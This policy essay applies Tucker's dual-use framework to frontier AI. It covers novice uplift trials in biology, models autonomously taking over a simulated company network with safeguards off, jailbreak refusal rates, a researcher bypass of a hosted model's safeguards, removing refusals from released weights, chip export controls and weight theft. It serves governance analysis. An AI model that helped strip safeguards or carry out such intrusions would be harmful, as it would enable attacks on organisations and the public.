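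Only hosted models and released weights need their own misuse rating, because a training run or a published method gives an attacker nothing to use until it has produced a model. The evidence is best for two kinds of misuse, biological weapons and attacks on computer networks. These need separate ratings because the evidence differs so much between them.

### Do models help novices in biology?

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew then whether such a model would enable a novice to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. The few earlier experiments had tested planning on paper and found little benefit from using a model. Chan and colleagues cite an OpenAI study of 100 people, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically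 insignificant advantage over the internet, and a RAND exercise in which attack plans were about equally viable with and without a model.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest trial so far in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either leading AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous answers. For eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together represent making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

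Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, but even that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62, a substantial help.

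This is weak evidence that models do not help. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. The result is better evidence against very large effects, at least for the models of mid-2025. The trial also made success easier in one respect, because the novices had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the separate tasks into one project.

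Models help much more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI also beat the experts. The comparison with experts somewhat favours the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, whereas the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Another limitation is that ten people answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, which made up six of the eight sets. The effect is still large. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice, so the novices were not using them as well as they could have. Despite the models'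 safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining sensitive information.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes from work of this kind that AI systems may give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, but that larger studies are needed to confirm this. Thorough studies are rare because they are expensive and raise legal and ethical problems, and some developers withhold their results as too sensitive. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether existing tests overstate or understate the risk. They also leave open whether models mainly enable novices or speed up experts.

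Chan and colleagues argue that how much AI helps with misuse depends on the user. A lone actor gains information and help with troubleshooting but still lacks practical skill. An organised group can pool skills and equipment to put the information to use. An insider at a laboratory can get around checks on identity and authorisation. A state gains proportionally least because it already has experts, but a small improvement to a large programme could matter more than a big improvement to a hopeless one. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that researchers then built and tested.

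### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The gap between the computer and the laboratory results bears on a debate about whether automation will replace unwritten know-how, or tacit knowledge. Chyba and Epstein expected that it would, while Vogel emphasized the continuing importance of such knowledge. Tucker (2011), in *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?*, was closer to Vogel's view. He distinguished personal tacit knowledge, which one person can learn from another or by trial and error, from communal tacit knowledge, which exists only in a team whose members have complementary skills. Communal knowledge is especially hard to move to a new laboratory, because the whole team's way of working has to move too.

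Tucker cited the virologist Jens Kuhn, who said that few people know how to turn a pathogen into a usable weapon and that those who do rarely publish, so terrorists who synthesised a virus would probably fail to weaponise it. Tucker also noted that predictions of "de-skilling" have a poor record. Between 1925 and 1955, promoters of plant breeding with X-rays and chemicals promised that amateur gardeners would soon be creating new varieties. The techniques did produce new roses and orchids, but amateurs never took up plant breeding with X-rays and chemicals.

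Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applies the same argument to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (2026). Her best evidence comes from the Soviet Union, which sent an anthrax weapon designed in Russia to a plant in Kazakhstan for production. The plant had detailed protocols, samples and trained staff, but still needed five years. Its staff made no headway until the designers came to work beside them, and then spent three more years adapting the process to local conditions. She sees little reason to think that a chatbot's instructions would be enough for a novice, who could not tell which of them were wrong, when written instructions were not enough for state-backed professionals.

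The opposing view is that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills of very different difficulty. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), by Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio, arranges these skills along a spectrum. It runs from basic manual techniques, which a beginner can learn in days with supervision or weeks without, to diagnosing failures that nobody has documented, which takes years to learn. The paper accepts that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* goes further, concluding that models like the three it tested from 2024 can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. RAND's researchers judged that all three gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic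 DNA, but the study did not have anyone follow the instructions.

Results from the Hong trial count against both sides. More than half of the novices grew cells without AI, though the task was expected to be hard for beginners because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. This supports Jia and colleagues' claim that people learn such skills quickly. But participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, so written advice may be a poor way to teach those skills.

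The trial's DNA-assembly task has been the most disputed. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for it, Hong and colleagues counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Only 12 finished, which implied a success rate of 21% at the bench. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that many participants had ordered the right materials along with several wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench was 12 out of 29, or 41%. Much of the failure came from bad advice on choosing materials, which involves no laboratory work, rather than from a lack of practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make those mistakes.

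The 41% is probably too high for people in general, because those who chose well despite bad advice may have been more able to begin with. Models also still trail experts in some respects. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory procedures, found them weaker on tasks that depend on an expert's sense of the best approach than on those that depend on drawing conclusions from data.

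Automation could eventually make some of this argument irrelevant. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the instruments, so the person making the request needs much less skill. The laboratory still needed skilled people to build it, prepare its chemicals and step in when equipment failed. The demonstrations involved only DNA, with no living cells or animals.

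On balance, personal tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier to misuse than Tucker thought in 2011, and better models will probably weaken it further. Communal tacit knowledge has held up better, perhaps only because no trial has tested it. The novices in these studies worked alone on separate tasks, whereas Tucker and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley were writing mainly about what a team needs to complete a whole programme.

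### Attacks on computer networks

An attack carried out entirely on a computer requires no practical laboratory skill. The best recent evidence on such attacks comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network on which testers can stage attacks safely. It is the hardest of the institute's recent ranges, which were built in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security. Its security controls are stronger than those of an earlier range, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

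OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took over the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, which suggests that the network was not easy to take over. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run was $168. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports. No model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company until April.

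Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. Nobody defended the network while the models worked, a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers intended, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards against misuse. Because of the first two, the results probably overstate what the models would achieve against an alert company. The effect of the missing safeguards depends on whether the unit being scored is the hosted model or the weights. A customer of the hosted model would face the safeguards, so the test does not show what a customer could do. Someone with the weights could train the refusals away, so testing without safeguards is realistic for that person.

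It is uncertain how much misuse the safeguards prevent. OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made eight attempts would have a roughly even chance of getting at least one answer. But one answer is not a completed attack, and a provider that monitors its accounts may notice the refused attempts.

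The results pass Tucker's test of adding to the harm that existing technology allows. Skilled people could already break into company networks, but they were scarce and expensive. A model that does it for the price of a hotel room could let far more attackers try far more targets. Under its own rules, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre responded to the December results by urging organisations to reassess their resilience now.

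### The presumption of hostile intent

The trials and network tests measure what someone could do with a model, while Tucker's procedure assumes that someone wants to do it. Tucker did not rate intent because that would require speculation about motives that the evidence could not support, particularly for non-state groups. Moodie, in his review for the Arms Control Association, thinks this oversimplifies the problem. He grants that even intelligence agencies find intent hard to judge, but he wants assessors to try, and he takes his best argument from one of the case studies in Tucker's book.

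Caitríona McLeish and Brian Balmer wrote that study on the V-agents, the family of nerve agents that includes VX. The British work on them drew on Amiton, a compound developed as an insecticide. A network of people in government and private companies had to move Amiton from the civilian to the military sector and turn it into a weapon, because its toxicity alone did not make it one. Tucker accepted that this history contradicts the idea that dual use is inherent in a technology and leads inevitably to hostile use. Moodie asked why the framework then automatically assumes hostile intent.

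Assuming intent introduces little error for network attacks, because criminals have already used Claude for extortion and a service sold to the general public will always have some customers like them. The objection is more serious for biological weapons. Very few groups have ever tried to make one, and the V-agents and the Soviet anthrax weapon both needed organisations that somebody deliberately built and paid for. An assessor who assumes the intent may also come to assume that such an organisation exists, and therefore that most of the work of making a weapon is already done.

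AI changes the V-agent lesson in one respect. In the Zero Energy runs, the models did by themselves what would otherwise have taken a team of specialists, and nothing comparable has happened in biology. Where a model can replace the network of people, someone with a hostile purpose needs fewer collaborators, so fewer people might refuse to help or report it.

Assessors can answer part of Moodie's objection by stating whose misuse they are rating, using categories such as Chan and colleagues' lone actors, groups, insiders and states. They can also ask for explicit estimates of likelihood, which Tucker's four factors do not include. The Forecasting Research Institute attempted this in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Its forecasters judged that if a future repeat of the Hong trial found that AI multiplied novices' success by five, a human-caused outbreak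 would be about twice as likely. These estimates are uncertain, and the same group of experts and forecasters had greatly overestimated how many participants would finish the original trial. But the forecasters evidently did not think a fivefold gain in skill would make an outbreak five times as likely, and a procedure that presumes intent cannot reflect that difference.

### Rating hosted models and released weights

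The ratings below follow Tucker's method and assume a lone actor or small group without state backing.

| Factor | Hosted model, network attack | Released weights, network attack | Hosted model, biology | Released weights, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of misuse | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Accessibility | High | High | High | High |
| Magnitude of harm | High | Medium | High | High |
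| Imminence | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Average | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Risk of misuse | High | High | Medium | Medium |

Accessibility is high throughout because almost anyone can open an account or download a file. Hosted models score medium on ease of misuse because refusals and monitoring make them harder to abuse. These safeguards don't also lower the accessibility score, since that would credit the provider twice. Released weights score high on ease of misuse because one skilled person can strip out the refusals and pass the altered copy on to people with less skill.

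For network attacks, released weights get a lower score for magnitude because the best open-weight models are some months behind the best hosted ones, and the models that beat Zero Energy were hosted. An assessor could instead rate the harm as high and the imminence as medium, reasoning that equally capable open weights will arrive later. The average would be the same, as long as the assessor counts the delay only once.

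In biology, ease of misuse is low compared with Tucker's own cases, because Smithson rated chemical micro devices medium and a biological weapon takes more skill than they do. Imminence is medium because the models' advice has improved since 2025, but the largest laboratory trial found no clear effect. Models with released weights score no worse than hosted models here, since safeguards hardly hindered Zhang and colleagues' novices and users of both face the same difficulties in the laboratory. It is also less certain in biology that models add to existing dangers, because the evidence comes mostly from work done at a computer.

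The biology rating depends on the dispute over tacit knowledge. Jia and colleagues would presumably score ease of misuse as medium, which would raise the average to 2.5, and Tucker's rounding would make that high. The rating for network attacks is much steadier, but partly because averaging hides changes in ease of misuse, the factor a provider can do most about. If a provider's safeguards became perfect, ease of misuse would fall to low, but the average would fall only to 2.5, and the hosted model would still rate high even though it would no longer help any attacker.

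Each unit is rated in two fields and takes the higher rating, because a lower risk in one field does not reduce the danger in the other. Hosted models and released weights both rate high for risk of misuse, and the next step is to assess their governability. Training runs and methods also rate high, because each can lead to a hosted model or released weights.

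## Scoring embodiment: weights, chips and hosted access

On embodiment, Tucker scores hardware high for governability, intangible information low and a mixture of the two medium. Export controls rest on a similar idea. In *Cybertechnology as Dual-Use Technology*, Reppy (2012) points out that the standard dual-use examples, such as jet engines and satellites, are material objects, and that the policies for them implicitly assume any technology "can be mapped on to something material". Frontier AI only partly fits that assumption, because the model itself is a file but training it, or running it for many users, takes a great deal of hardware.

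### Why weights count as information

A model with a trillion weights, also called parameters, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, if each weight occupies one byte. A connection that carries a billion bits per second, which many offices have, can transfer it in about 2 hours 13 minutes. Developers often shrink models to half a byte per weight, which reduces quality somewhat but cuts the transfer to about 67 minutes. The recipient gets a perfect copy, and the owner still has the original.

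Model weights can be sent without shipping a disk, so a customs officer has nothing to stop. One could object, as Kelle did about DNA, that the file is always on some physical disk. But as with synthetic DNA, it is more useful to look at the physical step needed to use the information. Weights do nothing until someone loads them onto chips, so the analysis should focus on the chips.

### The hardware behind the file

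A single server can run one copy of the trillion-weight model for a small group of users. Manufacturers sell servers with eight Nvidia H200s, data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, which together can hold the weights. A company with millions of customers needs many such servers, and so does an attacker who wants thousands of copies working at once.

Training takes far more. Training on 10 trillion fragments of text takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per fragment. An H200 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If the developer gets 40% of that in practice, it needs about 19,500 chips to finish in 90 days. Those chips would draw about 14 megawatts, not counting cooling or other equipment.

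Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, build their case for governing AI through its hardware on figures of this sort. They name four properties of computing power, or "compute":

- It is detectable, because large-scale training and use need thousands of chips in big data centres that consume a lot of power.
- It is excludable, because a seller can keep a physical chip from a buyer, which is much harder to do with data, algorithms or trained models.
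- It is quantifiable, because people can easily measure, report and verify it.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, because a few companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the most advanced lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon.

Events in 2025 and 2026 have tested all four.

### Can a government find the chips and keep them from people?

Finding a data centre is easier than finding out who uses it. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, operated openly as a certified Nvidia cloud provider. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports suspicions that it sold Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, recounts the history, drawing on the New York Times. In late 2023 the US government blocked sales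 of advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later a newly formed Singaporean entity took ownership of Megaspeed, and four days after that Nvidia certified the company. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, yet it secured a commitment from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent them on chips. The suppliers shipped without a licence because on paper the buyer was Singaporean. Satellite photographs of the data centres would not have shown who owned Megaspeed, how it was funded or who its customers were.

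Excludability has held up less well than detectability. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four US federal cases since 2025 in which smugglers used shell companies and false paperwork to move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. The total is probably larger, since these cases include only the smuggling that prosecutors caught. *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) summarises an investigation that puts the trade in the billions of dollars. At roughly $30,000 a chip, every $100 million buys about 3,300 chips.

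Gaps in the rules also let some chips through. McGuire notes that US controls do not prohibit selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States, so Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker and a main supplier to Megaspeed, could buy them without a licence. Licensing also has weaknesses. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved sales of H200 chips to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared to be vacant and whose owners had links to a blacklisted fund.

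Renting was the largest gap, because for years a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it could not buy. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) quotes Congressman Josh Gottheimer's complaint that adversaries were "simply renting what they can't buy". A bill he introduced in June 2026 would have done little about this directly, because it only let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse.

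Chips are still governable, because smugglers have to pay middlemen, forge documents and risk prison, none of which is necessary to download a file. But the controls seem to raise costs and cause delays for a well-funded buyer without stopping the purchase. They have almost no effect on the lone criminals and small groups considered in the misuse rating, who would not train a frontier model anyway.

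### Can anyone count them?

US export rules give regulators a usable unit, "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800. A rule issued in November 2026 requires a licence when a data centre gives Chinese companies access to chips totalling more than 12 million units, or about 760 H200s.

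Compute is easy to measure for someone inside the data centre with the owner's permission, but not yet for a government trying to find out where chips went after the first sale. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, senators pressed him repeatedly on how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. McGuire reports that Huang could not or would not answer. Investigators will have to reconstruct the figure from the records of Nvidia and all its customers.

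A count also doesn't show what the chips are doing. The November rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products or posts for each user. The same kinds of chip can run recommender systems and train language models, so an inspector has to examine the workload as well as the equipment.

### Fewer chips, other suppliers, smaller models

Nvidia's share of China's market for AI servers fell from roughly 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, according to Mills, while Chinese chip makers reached 41%. The supply chain is therefore less concentrated than Sastry and colleagues found, at least at the design stage. But these are shares of servers sold, not of computing power, and a Chinese-made server may do less work than an American one. The supply chain is more concentrated further back, in the machines that make chips, and that concentration now matters most for control. Chinese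 designers still depend on advanced manufacturing equipment, much of it from the Dutch company ASML, and some have used shell companies to have chips made by TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea, which the November rule tries to stop.

Better training methods are a different kind of threat because they let developers use fewer chips, which means controls have to block smaller quantities. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from a Chinese developer, describes a model with 671 billion weights that uses only 37 billion of them for each fragment of text. Since the computation needed for training depends on the weights in use, this cuts the number of operations by a factor of about 18. The final run, not counting earlier experiments, took a little under two months on 2,048 chips, and the model performed about as well as leading American ones on many tests. The same run would take about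 five months on 760 chips of similar speed, which is just inside the November threshold.

Anthropic's tests in June 2026 give some evidence of what smaller models can do. Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's newest hosted model, Fable 5, and used it to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic reports that less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including its small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the incident was minor. The tasks were also easy, and being able to do them would not have been enough to take over the UK institute's Zero Energy network. Still, controls on large clusters cannot prevent harm that a small model can already cause.

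Efficiency gains help developers with many chips as well as those with few. A developer with 20,000 chips can use the same methods to train a better model than before. Hardware therefore remains a good point of control for the most capable model at any given time, but it becomes a steadily worse one for any fixed level of ability.

### Hosted access

Users of a hosted model get a service but never the system that provides it, so to them the model is neither hardware nor information. Tucker's biological cases include almost nothing like this. Even a gene-synthesis company that screens its orders has no further control over the DNA once it ships. The closest parallel is magnetic stimulation in a clinic, where the patient gets the treatment and the clinic keeps the machine.

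Using a hosted model also differs from renting chips. Someone who rents chips can run almost any software on them, including a training program or an open-weight model with its refusals removed. A hosted-model customer gets only the answers that the provider's systems let through, and only for as long as the provider allows.

In June 2026 the US government used a provider's power to cut off access to a model. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on 9 June: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected partners in defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that an order arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required the company to cut off all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not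 reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for everyone. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that it did so late that evening. The shutdown took under seven hours and removed a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Every user got the new filter at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a safer version and hope that people switch. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks, which no developer can do for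 a model running on somebody else's computer.

The control was also crude, because the government wanted to exclude foreigners but could do so only by excluding Americans as well. A provider that verified identities could block users more selectively, but its customers would lose some privacy. Informal pressure can also work. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Washington asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

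It is also unclear whether the government had the legal power it used. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it is unsettled whether a provider has exported anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply. According to Tech Policy Press, the weights typically stay on servers in the United States, and only access to the capability crosses the border.

### From the 2025 rule on weights to late 2026

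The US government tried to control weights directly before it tried to control access. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries, and it created a new entry on the control list, 4E091, for the weights of closed models above a threshold of training compute. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the aim was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving countries and companies that accepted security conditions access to the best US models and the chips to train them.

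The rule left out published weights because nobody can contain a file after its worldwide release. That choice fits Tucker's criterion well, since it put the licence requirement on weights still held by a company that could comply with it.

Nobody ever had to comply with the rule, because the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the requirements days before most of them were due to take effect on 15 May 2025. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the later changes, attributes the decision to protests from industry and from US partners and allies. The rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months.

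Chip policy then loosened in some respects and tightened in others. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, eased its rules on exports to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusing licences for certain chips, up to the level of the H200, with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register include a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States, and a requirement that buyers screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

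The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, tightened controls mainly on renting chips. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than the threshold amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, and centres that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence. McGuire describes the change as a prohibition on renting large quantities of restricted chips, but the bureau will review applications case by case. A separate provision requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements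 are exempt from this provision.

Morrison Foerster notes that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share work as a unit. This works better for training, which needs chips in constant communication, than for running a finished model. Separate copies of a model don't have to communicate, and a customer could rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected companies.

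The same November rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and deleted entry 4E091. On 5 December 2026 the position was as follows:

| Target | US control |
|---|---|
| Chips sold to China | Licence required; case-by-case review up to the level of the H200 |
| Chips sold to the five diversion-risk countries | Licence required, with an exception for US-headquartered companies |
| Chips rented to Chinese companies from overseas data centres | Licence required above the threshold |
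| Closed weights | No dedicated entry on the control list |
| Published weights | None |
| Access to hosted models | No standing rule; individual orders, on a disputed legal basis |

Congress may soon add to the controls on hardware. McGuire expects it to pass two bills. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China, for at least 18 months, of Blackwell chips, a more advanced generation than the H200. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

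The government has thus moved towards controlling hardware, as the embodiment criterion would recommend. Its treatment of open weights is harder to justify. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, writes that the administration's voluntary safety review of new frontier models reportedly exempts open-weight models from US companies. Yet those weights can be controlled only before release. A mandatory scheme may also be unconstitutional, because it is unclear whether weights count as speech, as Vagle (2026) explains in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

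### Protecting weights from theft

A hosted model is governable only as long as its weights stay with the host. Weights can leak easily. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. A rival can also imitate a model without its weights by training on its answers.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024) catalogues 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown software flaws. It defines five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states, and concludes that reaching that level would take much more investment over several years. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets a lower target, which excludes defending against the most sophisticated state attackers. The company introduced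 more than 100 security measures aimed at threats such as criminal groups.

One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, so a large file takes a long time to steal. At a million bits per second, a terabyte takes 93 days to leave, which gives monitoring staff time to notice. The limit does not stop an employee from carrying out a disk, and an attacker can halve the time by first compressing the weights to half a byte each.

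Commercial success makes the weights harder to protect. Customers can reach Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as Anthropic's own, and each additional site that holds a copy of the weights has to be guarded. Attacks are also getting cheaper, as the Zero Energy runs showed, and developers now have to assume that thieves have such models. It is reasonable to expect well-run companies to keep weights from ordinary criminals, but the public evidence does not support the same confidence about a determined state.

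### Scores for the four units

| Unit | Embodiment score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training run | High | Consists mainly of thousands of chips in large data centres |
| Hosted model | Medium | Information, held on hardware that an identifiable company controls |
| Released weights | Low | A file that anyone can copy and nobody can recall |
| Methods for building models | Low | Papers, code and know-how |

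Training runs should keep their high embodiment score despite the objection that better methods keep replacing hardware with information. DeepSeek's run needed far fewer chips than its number of weights would suggest, and a strict assessor could call any run a mixture of chips, data and skill. But the score is for frontier runs, and frontier developers use more chips as well as better methods. The high score does not carry over to training models that are a year behind.

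For hosted models, the events of June 2026 suggest that a medium score is too low. Users lost access in seven hours, and no customs service has ever recalled hardware that quickly. Burnside, writing for a law firm's clients, warns that the government now knows the tool works and expects the government to use it again. Such control would justify a high score if nobody could steal the weights. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while other companies offered comparable abilities. He may well be right, but Tucker scores the number of suppliers under diffusion.

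Released weights still need chips to run, which is the best argument for giving them more than a low score. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that although developers lose control on publication, export controls can still reduce the risks if they act on the right chokepoints. This is a good reason to control large purchases and rentals of chips, but it does not make the file itself more governable. One eight-chip server is enough to run a trillion-weight model, and smaller models need even less hardware.

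Tucker counts know-how as intangible wherever it is kept, so methods score low even though much of the know-how is in people's heads rather than in papers, as it was with the Soviet anthrax weapon. Companies can bind engineers to secrecy, and "deemed export" rules can cover what they tell foreign colleagues, but engineers change employers and talk to one another.

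## Scoring maturity and rate of advance

A technology keeps changing while people write rules for it. Two of Tucker's criteria deal with this. Maturity affects when a government should act, and rate of advance affects how long its rules will suit the technology.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the timing problem in 1980. As Genus and Stirling recount in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he argued that people can control a technology in its early stages but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do know, control "has become costly and slow" because the technology is entrenched, meaning that companies, customers and other technologies have adapted to it.

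Tucker's maturity rule follows from combining the two halves of the dilemma. As a technology develops, its harms become better known but it becomes harder to control, so his "sweet spot" lies in the middle. In *Lessons from History*, a chapter of Tucker's 2010 report, Tu makes a similar point about export controls, which he thinks may be useful while there are few suppliers but weaken as a technology spreads.

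The rule assumes that a technology goes through a middle stage, when its dangers are known and it is not yet difficult to control. If a technology reaches most of its users in days but its dangers take months to discover, there is no such stage, because the technology is already difficult to control by the time its dangers are known.

Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies and decisions they could easily correct if they proved mistaken, rather than rely on finding the right moment to act. According to Genus and Stirling, his warning signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. The hardware behind frontier AI has all four. *Trends in AI*, a set of measurements by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the time to build a gigawatt-scale data centre at about two years. The models themselves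 are easy to correct when hosted, but not once their weights are released.

### Three answers on maturity

Chat assistants are mature by ordinary standards, with hundreds of millions of users. Widespread commercial use scores medium on Tucker's scale.

Each new model, however, goes through its own development stage. While a company is training and testing a model, it has one maker and hardly any users, a situation Tucker scores high. This stage can end abruptly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, in early September 2026, said the model was going to a limited set of organisations that day and would reach all the main paid ChatGPT plans "over the coming days". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that running METR's standard tests on a model typically takes at least one to two weeks. Outside testers who first see a model on release day will therefore finish after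 the limited release is over. About three months after Astra's launch, the UK AI Security Institute published its finding that the model could take over a hardened test network.

All of this can change, because a company can give testers earlier access or extend the limited release, and a government could require either.

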